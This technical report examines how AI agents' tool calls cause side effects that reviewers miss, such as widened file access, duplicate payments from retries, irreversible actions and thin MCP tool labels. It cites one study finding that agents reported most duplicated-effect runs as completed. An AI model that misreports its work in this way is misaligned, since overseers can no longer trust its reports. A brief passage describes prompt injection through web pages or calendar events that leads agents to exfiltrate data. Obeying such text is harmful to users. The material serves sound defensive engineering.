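When a request gives a service an existing role that can read every customer record, the role's permissions stay the same, but the service can now read those records, and so, indirectly, can anyone who can change its code. AWS requires the caller to have permission to pass that role to a service. This restricts who can send such a request, but a reviewer still has to look up what the role can reach.

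Cloud roles also pass down from a folder to the projects inside it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, a folder named Engineering contains three projects, `example-prod`, `example-dev` and `example-test`. A contractor who needs to see the test project should get a role on that project. If an agent grants the role on Engineering instead, the contractor can also see the live system, `example-prod`.

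A storage bucket can have its own policy, which lists who may read or write its contents. If the policy lets anyone read the bucket, uploading a customer list publishes it. A reviewer has reason to look closely at a call that edits the policy, because the call is plainly about access. The upload is easier to overlook because the request contains only the file's name and data.

### Links and organisation-wide defaults

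A sharing link gives access to whoever has its address, within limits that the caller or the organisation sets. In OneDrive and SharePoint, a program can request one like this:

```
POST /me/drive/items/F-88/createLink
{"type": "view"}
```

If a caller requests a read-only link without the `scope` argument, which specifies who may use the link, Microsoft creates the organisation's default type of link. According to Microsoft's guide to sharing settings, an administrator can set that default to specific people, everyone in the organisation or anyone with the link. A stricter setting on one site can override the "anyone" default, so the same request may produce a public link on one site and an internal link on another.

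A person who creates the link in an Office app may not notice the default either. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to configure the default sharing link type* describes these settings as "not highly visible to users". The University of Tsukuba's *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023) describes a change to the university's default. Copied links had let anyone who knew the address edit the file, but after the change they worked only for people who already had access.

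A public link has no list of readers, so nobody can calculate its effective access. Microsoft warns that an organisation can't track who has access through such a link or who has used it. Creating a link can also take access away. According to Microsoft's documentation, the first share removes all the file's existing permissions if the call sets `retainInheritedPermissions` to false.

Changing a setting can restore old access. If an organisation turns off external sharing in SharePoint and later turns it back on, guests who had access before regain it. Google's shared drives also keep an outsider's permission while a setting blocks it. An administrator who turns sharing back on to send one file to a new supplier could therefore restore access for dozens of former suppliers, even though the API call doesn't specify a file or person.

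### Making a repository public

A request to make a GitHub repository public is at least open about its purpose:

```
PATCH /repos/acme/tools
{"private": false}
```

Making a GitHub repository public can expose more than the current version of the code. A repository also stores earlier versions, so a password that a programmer deleted two years ago may still be there. GitHub warns that the history and logs of Actions, its system for automatic builds and deployments, also become visible to everyone. The change also disables all push rulesets, which restrict what people can add to the repository.

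A reviewer who checked only the latest files would miss the old password and anything confidential in the logs. Publishing a clean copy of the code in a new repository may be safer, but outsiders would then be unable to see the history that explains how the code developed.

### Calls that never mention sharing

Most of these calls have names that describe the caller's immediate task:

| Call | What the request names | Who may gain access |
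|---|---|---|
| Move a file | A file and a folder | Everyone who can read the folder |
| Add a group member | A group and a person | That person, to everything the group can reach |
| Create a service | A service and a role | The service and people who control its code |
| Upload a file | A file and a bucket | Everyone whom the bucket's policy admits |
| Turn on external sharing | A setting | Guests from earlier invitations |

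A rule that stops calls containing `share` or `permission` would let most of these through.

The HTTP method helps little in identifying requests that change access, because moving a file and correcting its title can both be PATCH requests. Restricting the agent's token may not help either, because an agent that edits documents probably already has `Files.ReadWrite`, the least powerful permission that lets an app move a user's files in OneDrive. If the host required approval for every move, it would also hold up the many moves between private folders that don't change anyone's access.

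### Why moving the file back is not enough

Moving F-88 back to its private folder in Drive would restore its original list of three readers. In SharePoint, moving it back after a bulk move to another site wouldn't restore the lawyer's access, because the first move discarded the file's own permissions. In either system, anyone who opened the salary plan before it was moved back may still remember it or have a copy on their laptop.

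Even a short exposure can matter. Suppose each of the 237 new readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening the file on any working day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them opens it within five days is

**1 − 0.999^(237 × 5) ≈ 69%**

The daily chance is invented, and the real one depends on where the file appears and what it is called. If the provider keeps access logs, they can replace the guess with a list of people who opened the file, but they can't show whom those people told.

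If the owner of a public repository makes it private again, GitHub detaches its existing forks and leaves them public, so copies can remain on GitHub. An exposed password is easier to deal with than an exposed salary, because the business can make the password useless by changing it.

### Simulators that replay old requests

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator lets an administrator test a change to an allow policy before making it. It works in four steps:

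1. It collects the records of access attempts from the last 90 days.
2. It checks each attempt against the current policies, including inherited ones.
3. It checks each attempt again with the proposed change.
4. It reports the attempts whose result would differ.

Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* says results take several minutes, which is reasonable for a planned change but slow for an agent that makes a call every few seconds.

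A replay is good at finding lost access, because people who need something have usually used it recently, but it is much worse at finding exposure. If such a simulator covered F-88, it would probably report no changes, because the 237 new readers had never tried to open a file they didn't know existed. It would report a gain only for someone whose earlier attempt had failed. Google says the aim is to make sure a change won't remove access people need, and Google Cloud's simulator for deny policies has much the same purpose.

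The Policy Simulator has other gaps. It supports resource types from only six Google Cloud services, and it can't evaluate grants that depend on a condition such as the time of day. A simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access records for the period, which a busy live system could easily exceed. If the administrator isn't allowed to see a group's members, the result for an affected access attempt may be "unknown". The tool reports unknown results and lists the permissions it couldn't simulate, so a careful reader can tell whether a report that shows no changes is incomplete.

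Uber built a similar simulator after an accidental policy change stopped Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders. About 10% of Uber's manual policy changes remove access, and these automatically start a simulation, which takes about 30 seconds. Uber acknowledges that many of the other 90% could grant more access than intended, but its engineers don't count how many did. Prioritizing lost access is understandable, since customers complain within minutes when an order page breaks, whereas excess access can go unnoticed for years.

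### Analysers that compare permissions

An access analyser is much better at detecting exposure than a replay of past attempts, because it examines the policies themselves. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, for example, uses logical reasoning to work out which requests a policy would allow. It can flag a bucket that outsiders could read even if none has tried, and it can check whether a proposed policy would allow anything that the old one didn't.

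The analyser can't determine whether the business intended the access it finds. A policy that lets everyone read a bucket is appropriate for a public website's pictures but not for invoices. Policies also don't show what a program does with its access. In the `sales-totals` example, an analyser could list the service as the only new reader of the customer records. If a bug in the service displayed those records on a web page, every visitor could read them even though no policy lists those visitors.

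Before a file move, a host could compare who can read the file now with who could read it afterwards. It would fetch the permissions of the file and the destination folder, expand any groups into their members and apply the provider's rules. Drive's API helps by marking which permissions a file inherits. For F-88, the prompt could then show "3 readers now, 240 after the move", which would make most reviewers stop.

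The count would still be incomplete if the host couldn't list a group's members or if the folder had a public link. It would also be accurate only for that day, because everyone who joins the staff group next year will be able to read the salary plan.

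## What happens when a call is repeated or undone?

If a call gets no response, the agent has to act without knowing whether the call worked. If it sends the call again, a payment that a reviewer approved once may be made twice. Carrying on as if the call had worked, or trying to undo it, can also be a mistake. Undoing a call can fail even when its outcome is known.

### When no response arrives

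Trofimov and Novikov separate what happened in the world from what the caller observed. Suppose an agent charges customer C-204 €300 for an invoice:

| Step | In the world | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider receives the request and charges C-204 €300 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The connection breaks before the response gets back | A timeout |
| 3 | The agent sends the request again, and the provider charges another €300 | A success |

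C-204 has now paid €600. If the connection had broken before the first request reached the provider, the agent would have seen the same timeout and the same success, but C-204 would have paid only €300. Square's *Idempotency*, a guide from another payment company, uses much the same example to explain how a customer can pay twice.

In this model, the first charge either happened or didn't, and "unknown" means only that the caller doesn't know which. The caller may also be unable to tell after receiving an error message. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a request may have had side effects even if the response was status code 500, which indicates a server error.

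After the timeout, the agent can settle the matter in three ways:

| Choice | If the first charge happened | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | C-204 pays twice | C-204 pays once, as intended |
| Assume success | The records are correct | The business marks an unpaid invoice as paid |
| Compensate with a refund | The refund cancels the charge | The business gives away €300 |

Waiting avoids all three errors but leaves the invoice unsettled. The agent could also look up C-204's payments, which often works but can miss a charge the provider is still processing. Outside tools usually don't offer callers the kind of recovery procedure that cooperating database systems use to agree on what happened, so the outcome may stay unknown.

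### How an idempotency key prevents a duplicate

With an idempotency key, the agent can retry safely. The client chooses a unique value and sends it with every attempt at the same operation:

```
POST /v1/payments
Idempotency-Key: "inv-881"
{"customer": "C-204", "amount": 300, "currency": "EUR"}
```

| Step | Without a key | With the key `inv-881` |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The provider charges €300 | The provider charges €300 and saves its response under `inv-881` |
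| The connection breaks | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
| Second request | The provider charges another €300 | The provider finds `inv-881` and returns the saved response |
| Total charged | €600 | €300 |

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, when a request to the payment API reuses an idempotency key, the server compares its arguments with those of the original request and returns an error if they differ. If the original request is still running, the second gets a conflict error. An agent that reacted to that error by generating a new key could start a second payment.

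The protection can expire. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and would then treat a retry as a new payment, so it tells developers to stop retrying after a day and find out what happened another way. Amazon Pay stores its keys indefinitely.

A badly chosen key can cause a different error. Suppose C-204 pays invoice 881 in two equal instalments on the same day. If both requests used the key `inv-881`, the provider would treat the second instalment as a retry and not charge for it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time period. If the host recalculated that key for a retry after a new period began, the two attempts would have different keys and the customer could pay twice.

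The Idempotency-Key header has no finished standard. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose one in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, but they warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will act on the key. PayPal uses a header with a different name, and Square requires the key in the request body. A reviewer who sees a key in a request therefore still has to check that this provider recognises it.

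### Eight ways for a workflow to go wrong

The double payment is one of eight anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue:

| Anomaly | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | C-204 pays an invoice twice |
| Missing effect | The caller finishes a task although a necessary step never happened | An agent closes an order that nobody paid for |
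| Orphaned compensation | The caller undoes an action without knowing whether it happened | A business refunds a charge it may never have made |
| Uncompensated residue | The caller abandons a task, but one of its effects remains | A traveller keeps a useless plane ticket |
| Premature effect | An action that may not stand takes effect before the task is settled | A job offer goes out before the manager approves it |
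| Contaminated speculation | A final action depends on something that the caller later cancels | Invitations name a meeting room that is no longer reserved |
| Conflicting effects | Two independent tasks change the same thing in no agreed order | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction remains after the caller undoes the action | A supplier acts on an offer that the buyer withdraws |

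The first three entries in the catalogue correspond to the three choices after a timeout. The next three come from the order of steps within a task, and the last two come from other tasks or people. The catalogue leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as booking a trip to the wrong city.

The leftover ticket comes from an example in which an agent has €1,500 to spend on a trip and books the flight and hotel at the same time to save time:

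| Step | In the world | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The airline sells a €900 ticket and the hotel takes a €700 booking | Two successes |
| 2 | The trip costs €1,600 | It is €100 over budget |
| 3 | The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel | The hotel confirms |
| 4 | The agent tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable | The airline refuses |

The traveller has lost €900, although both bookings succeeded and the agent always had accurate information about what had happened. A reviewer who looked at each call separately could have approved both, since each price was within the budget. The agent could have avoided the loss by getting both prices first, or by placing a hold on the flight that would expire automatically.

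In the supplier example, the agent can undo its own action but not the reaction to it. Suppose the offer is to buy 200 chairs:

| Step | In the world | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends the offer | The offer has gone out |
| 2 | The supplier buys wood for the chairs | Nothing |
| 3 | The agent withdraws the offer | The withdrawal has worked |
| 4 | The supplier still has the wood and the bill for it | Nothing |

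The agent's records would show an offer and a successful withdrawal, so it would have no reason to think that anyone had lost money.

### Four limits on what a caller can guarantee

A tool is a black box to a caller who can send it requests but can't see or control how it works. Trofimov and Novikov describe four guarantees that a caller can't, in general, provide just by calling such tools.

A caller that doesn't know whether a request succeeded can't always recover safely. Retrying, assuming success, or trying to undo the request could each be a mistake, and abandoning the task without a refund may leave a charge in place. The provider has to help, for example by accepting idempotency keys or offering a reliable way to check a request's status.

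Conflicts between irreversible actions can't always be repaired afterwards. Suppose two agents email C-204 different "final" prices. Normally, the repair would be to undo both actions and redo them in an agreed order, but a sent email can't be undone. Something has to coordinate the agents before either email goes out.

Compensation also can't undo outsiders' reactions. Once the supplier has seen the offer and bought wood, withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse the purchase. The caller can only control who sees the offer, and when.

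A caller can't ensure that either all or none of several irreversible actions at different providers happen. If an agent has to send a payment through one company and a signed contract through another, it could crash after sending the payment but before sending the contract. To prevent this, both providers would need to support a two-step procedure in which each promises that it can complete its part before either does so. Most web services and email servers have no such procedure.

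The authors derive these limits from their definitions and leave the formal proofs for later. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves a result closely related to the first limit. It concerns a caller without idempotency keys that decides whether to retry only from what it can observe. Let *T* be the longest it takes to finish the task if the original request disappeared, *λ* the delay before a new payment shows up in a lookup, and *δ* the time the provider takes to act on the original request. The caller will create a duplicate whenever

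**δ > T + λ**

Suppose the caller always finishes within 10 minutes and lookups lag by 2 minutes. If the original request has been lost, the caller must send another within those 10 minutes. If the provider is instead going to act on the original after 13 minutes, every lookup during the 10 minutes gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the caller sends another and C-204 pays twice. Better reasoning can't prevent this, because the caller has no evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

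### How often AI agents duplicate an effect

Li also measured how agents handle these situations. The experiment used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and deliberately caused faults in them. A hidden ledger recorded every effect. Across 25,930 runs with nine models, the instructions usually asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models created duplicates at these rates:

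| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its response never arrived | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | 8% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after the request, when the agent had already seen a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents usually looked up what had happened before retrying. In the third, the lookup found nothing because the service hadn't acted yet. In the last case, the agent received an ordinary success response, so only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

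The duplicate rate was 13% when agents had no way to look up an action's result, compared with about 30% for comparable actions with a lookup. Agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, while agents with one trusted it even when it couldn't show a delayed action. The simulated operator always knew the true result, but a real one might not.

Waiting before the lookup worked well when the delay was short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs. Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made every service accept them, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

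Many programming libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout without notifying the program that called them. With this kind of retry, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A reviewer could approve a single call that the library then sends several times.

Li caused the faults on purpose, so these figures don't show how often agents create duplicates in ordinary use. Runs without faults produced no duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on an agent's report.

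Small differences in a prompt's wording can also affect whether an agent uses the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for a retry and a useless one. When the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", that number fell to 10. Two related models used the valid key every time, so the weakness may be specific to Luna. A host could avoid the problem by attaching the key itself and reusing it for every retry.

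### Undoing a call takes another call

A compensation, such as a refund for a double payment, is a new action with its own permissions and its own ways to fail. The refund can time out just as the payment did, and the agent then has to decide whether to send it again. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that compensation doesn't erase the original action. If the second charge overdrew the customer's account, the customer may still owe the bank a fee after the refund.

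*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence about 50 systems, including 38 coding agents and other agent programs in practical use. None of the 38 offered a way to compensate for actions an agent had taken in outside systems. They relied more on approval prompts, isolated environments and undoing changes to local files.

Even local undo can cause damage. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost some of their own unsaved work with it. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work, and only 19 described a full recovery. Most of the reports came from pages where users file complaints, so the true success rate is probably much higher.

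### What transactional runtimes add

A transaction is a group of changes that a system treats as a unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Several research groups have built runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's calls, to bring something similar to agents. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by whether the runtime can undo or delay them. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation:

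1. Atomix makes the three bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later, although perhaps for a fee.
2. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. If all the bookings succeed and no earlier conflicting work remains, it sends the email.
4. If one fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

In 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied only on compensation sent 400. The advantage was smaller on customer-service tasks with frequent faults. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while a simpler method that restored a saved state and replayed the work completed 16.

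*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a whole task. Its runtime makes local changes in a private copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox, then checks everything together before releasing any of it. This can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may contain the key. Cordon stopped a forbidden effect in all 45 test workflows, compared with 14 for versions of existing defences. The workflows were built to contain such effects, so the result is weak evidence of how many problems Cordon would miss in everyday work.

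Both runtimes depend on correct information about the tools. Atomix works only if every call passes through it and someone has classified each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted messages. Cordon needs tools to declare what they read, change and send, and blocks or flags those that can't. Trofimov and Novikov found that each runtime keeps such declarations private, and that MCP's standard tool labels, which they counted across 98,291 tools, can't fully express what is needed.

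Holding an action back also works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side responds. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can record it or help compensate for it but can't take it back. None of the runtimes that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed can control how outsiders react.

### Reversibility belongs to the system

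People often call an action reversible because it feels minor or because the app has an undo button. A stricter test is whether the system can actually restore what was there. If *s* is again the stored data and *r(s)* is the data after a call *r*, the call is fully reversible if the caller can send some later request *c* such that

**c(r(s)) = s**

Whether *c* exists depends on the kind of action, but also on the specific case, the timing and the agent's permissions. An airline may refund one ticket and not another, or refund the same ticket on Monday but not on Tuesday. A deleted disk may be recoverable only for a period set by the provider. The agent may also have permission to make a payment but not to refund it.

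Often the equation holds only in part. After a charge and a refund, C-204's balance may be the same as before, but the provider's records contain two new entries and the business may have paid a fee. Whether the charge counts as reversed depends on which parts of *s* matter. Because *s* includes only the provider's data, the equation can hold exactly even when the supplier is still left with the wood.

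Zhu and colleagues therefore hold that a provider has to state explicitly whether an action can be reversed, and they don't infer this from a successful delete. An agent that creates a draft and deletes it may have restored the earlier state. If it sends a message and then deletes the record of it, the delete may also succeed, but the recipient still has the message.

Providers could make more actions reversible. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside systems should accept an identifier for an agent's whole task, pass it on to every system they call, and be able to revert all the effects marked with it. If the sales, accounting and delivery systems all did this, a business could cancel a mistaken invoice and van booking with one request, provided the van had not yet arrived.

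## Do documentation and tool labels disclose the effects?

Providers know their own rules, so a reviewer could learn most of a call's effects if the provider wrote them down. Some do this well in their manuals, as Stripe does for deleting a customer. But when a host gives an agent hundreds of tools, reviewers can't be expected to read all the manuals, so the host needs the same facts in a form that software can use.

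### What an OpenAPI description records

OpenAPI is a standard format for describing a web API in a file that programs can read. Version 3.2 came out in September 2025. In this format, an entry for the invented deletion of a customer might look like this:

```
/v1/customers/{id}:
  delete:
    summary: Delete a customer
    parameters:
      - {name: id, in: path, required: true, schema: {type: string}}
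    responses:
      "204": {description: Customer deleted}
```

An OpenAPI entry for an endpoint gives the path, method, arguments and possible responses, which is enough for a program to generate working client code. OpenAPI has no standard field for what a call costs, whom it notifies or which other objects it deletes. An author can mention these effects in a free-text description, but a file that leaves them out is still valid.

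The format describes automatic messages better. Its `callbacks` field describes requests that a call may cause the provider to send to an address the caller supplied, and its `webhooks` field describes other requests the provider may send. Both fields cover the form of the message, but they can't show which webhooks a particular account has set up, because the file is the same for every customer.

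Anyone can extend an OpenAPI description with fields whose names begin with `x-`. OpenAI defined one, `x-openai-isConsequential`, for APIs that developers connect to custom versions of ChatGPT. If it is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every call. If it is missing, ChatGPT treats GET requests as inconsequential and all others as consequential, so it can misclassify a GET request that changes data or a POST request that only reads it. Another extension, SLA4OAI, describes an API's price plans and usage limits. Software ignores extensions it doesn't recognise, so neither one helps a reviewer whose host doesn't support it.

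### MCP's four annotations

Besides describing an MCP tool in words, its author can attach annotations. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on Model Context Protocol's blog, explain the four that describe behaviour:

| Annotation | What it answers | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool only read? | No |
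| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, could it destroy something instead of only adding? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the caller safely repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The defaults are worst-case values, so a host that followed them strictly would treat an unlabelled weather lookup as a tool that might destroy data. Hosts vary in how strictly they follow them. The last annotation is also vague, because "outside" could mean outside the user's computer or outside the company's network, depending on where the MCP server runs.

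The current Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the protocol's programming libraries, goes further and tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each host determines which servers to trust. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most hosts trust any server the user has installed, so a user who installs a server just to try it also causes those hosts to trust its annotations.

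### One call, four labels

Suppose the invented provider offers a tool named `close_account`. When an agent calls it for C-204, the server deletes 1,200 files, charges €300 for ending the contract early and emails the four colleagues who lose access. An honest author would label it like this:

```
{"name": "close_account",
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true,
                 "idempotentHint": false, "openWorldHint": true}}
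```

All four values are correct, but they are also the defaults, so they give a strict host no information beyond what it would assume about an unlabelled tool. A tool that deletes one comment from a public forum and notifies the comment's author could have the same labels.

| Effect of the call | Closest label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes 1,200 files | `destructiveHint: true` | How many files, and whether anyone can restore them |
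| Charges €300 | None | The charge itself |
| Emails four people | `openWorldHint: true` | The emails, since a web search has the same label |
| Sends the emails again if repeated | `idempotentHint: false` | Which of the effects would repeat |

Four yes-or-no values allow 16 combinations, but `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only for tools that change things, which leaves two combinations for read-only tools and eight for all others. `idempotentHint` also does not provide a way to repeat a call safely. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a tool that accepts an idempotency key can declare this only in its list of arguments, because no annotation exists for it.

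The labels describe the tool in general, so they are the same for every call. `close_account` has the same four values even in the test account, where C-204 is an empty record. The problem is worse for tools that accept free-form commands, such as the specification's example `execute_sql`, whose main argument is a database command. If the tool accepts every kind of command, one call might search a table and the next might erase it. An honest author then has to label the tool as destructive, so a host that stops destructive tools will also stop every search made with it.

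Even an accurate label can give false reassurance, because MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". An email or a charge adds something and destroys nothing. If several calls from the earlier examples were MCP tools, their authors could honestly label them like this:

| Call | Honest label | Effect that no label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Read ten rows of a 20-tebibyte table | Read-only | A charge of $125 |
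| Create a calendar event | Not destructive | An email to every attendee |
| Reserve computing capacity | Not destructive | $4,380 a month until someone cancels |
| Move the salary plan F-88 | Not destructive | 237 new readers |

A host that skipped approval for read-only tools would let the $125 search through, and one that stopped only destructive tools would let all four through.

### How many tools have labels

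Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. It contained 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 had an address reachable over the internet. They requested the tool list from each of these 9,234 servers without calling any tools, and 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations.

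That figure depends heavily on one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. The publisher's usual combination (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% of other publishers' tools. A label that a publisher has applied to thousands of tools may still be right, but it is poor evidence that somebody thought about each tool.

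Many of the labels are also redundant. `destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those are also labeled read-only, so the hint adds nothing. Only 12.9% of the tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools, are labeled as possibly destructive. These two figures hardly change when the dominant publisher is excluded.

The 3.1% counts only declarations, so it doesn't estimate how many tools are destructive. Under the defaults, a host should also treat the 26.0% of tools with no annotations as possibly destructive. Among the tools with a label that applies, about three in four are labeled as changing things without destroying anything. Reviewers should still be careful with this group, because honest authors would put most calls that charge, email or share in it.

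For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own computer and are distributed through npm, a public library of JavaScript programs. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or passwords, and 195 started. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no annotations. Measured the same way, 41.5% of the tools in an earlier, hand-picked set of well-known servers had none.

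A third count, from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, is lower still. They collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP projects that ranked highly by stars on GitHub, and only 325 of the tools used annotations.

| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, servers reachable over the internet | 98,291 | 26.0% |
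| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked servers | About 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random draw of locally run servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The largest publisher accounts for most of the gap between the first figure and the random draw. Some of the rest may be chance, because every server in Afsar's draw that had tools labelled either all or none of them, and one server offered 300 tools, about 11% of the total. If its author had made the opposite choice, the 58.8% would have moved by about 11 points. The samples also contain different kinds of server, and companies that host public servers may take more care over labels than hobbyists who share a small program.

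The figure for popular projects is harder to explain. Afsar's hand-picked servers had more labels than the random sample, so one might expect popular projects to have more too. Shi and colleagues gathered their vulnerability reports in February 2026, months before the other two studies. If they collected the tools at about the same time, some developers may have added labels since. They also left out projects that generate tool definitions at runtime. A reviewer should probably expect about half of the tools from unfamiliar servers to have no labels, though the share could be much higher or lower.

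Shi and colleagues also read the tools' plain-language descriptions, which could disclose side effects with a phrase such as "also emails every attendee". About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, usually in a single sentence. Another 28% mentioned limits on how to use the tool, and 7% included security guidance. For tools that create stored data, such as a shopping basket, the specification recommends stating in the description how long the data will last, so that the model can take this into account before creating any.

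None of these studies measured how many labels are true. That would require running the tools or reading their code.

### What use is a label that may be false?

MCP's developers raised this problem while discussing the first annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. In the end, the specification called every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

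The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A strict host already treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous, so a label can change the host's behaviour only by marking the tool as read-only, non-destructive or safe to repeat. A dishonest author would want to make exactly those claims. A "destructive" label is much easier to believe, but strict hosts already treat unlabelled tools as destructive, so it helps only with lenient hosts, which would otherwise have let the tool run.

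Hungerford and colleagues reply that a hint can guide a host's policy even though it is not a guarantee. A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to believe their labels, and can let its agents use the read-only tools without asking. A host can also combine labels with other evidence. If a tool named `delete_customer` is labeled read-only, for instance, the host can ignore the label and stop the call. For anything that must not happen, they recommend controls that work even when a label is false, such as blocking the network connection or isolating the environment.

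This reply answers the objection for a company's own servers but hardly at all for a stranger's. Checking a label against a tool's name catches careless authors, but a dishonest author can choose an innocent name. The reply also mostly describes what hosts could do. In March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no host showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest thing in use was a read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

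Honest mistakes in labels may matter more than lies in everyday use. An author might label a tool correctly, then a year later make it send a notification email without updating the label. Trusting the author doesn't help in that case, and a sandbox that lets the tool contact its provider won't stop the email.

### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, MCP's developers had five open proposals for new annotations or similar features. Three would each add one hint: `secretHint`, `trustedHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. A fourth would add a broad set for company policies and user interfaces. The fifth, SEP-1913, written by employees of GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitive data. Draft code for it, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare how sensitive its data is, where the data comes from and goes, and how severe the outcome of a call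 could be.

SEP-1913 is partly a response to data theft that needs several tools. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or calendar event, and an agent that reads them may fetch private data with one tool and send it out with another. Labels for sensitivity and destination could help a host notice that combination, whereas the present labels describe each tool separately. A reviewer still could not learn from any of these labels that `close_account` costs €300.

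The *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists a proposal called Tool Resolution that comes closer to what a reviewer needs. It would add a check before a call, so the server could, in principle, describe one `execute_sql` command as a search and another as a deletion. The charter sets up an interest group, led by employees of GitHub and OpenAI, to discuss such ideas. An open question is whether MCP should have annotations that change from call to call. The group can recommend changes but can't make them.

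The maintainers have been wary of adding labels. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, reviewed an early draft of the broad proposal and couldn't see how the new annotations would change a host's behavior. Hungerford and colleagues suggest asking how every proposal would do so. A recipient count would easily pass this test, since a host could ask for approval when there are more than ten recipients, but a fixed label can't include a number that depends on the guest list.

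None of the proposals had become part of the standard by December 2026. The changelog for the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol lists no changes to the four hints. In late November, the protocol's official index listed no annotation proposals as accepted or finished, although it doesn't show whether any had been abandoned. The protocol's roadmap, updated on 16 November, doesn't list labels for tool behaviour as a priority. It has an item called "primitive annotations", but this concerns the intended audience and importance of content.

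The next version of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027, and everything in it must be final by mid-January. An older proposal also needs a sponsor and a place in the review queue before its next formal review. New annotations in March therefore look unlikely, and the following version is due in September 2027.

A provider can already add its own labels, such as `com.example/sends-email`, to an MCP tool's general-purpose `_meta` field. This suits a company that controls both the host and the MCP server. As with OpenAPI's `x-` fields, other organisations' hosts won't be able to interpret the labels.

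## Can a call be previewed before it runs?

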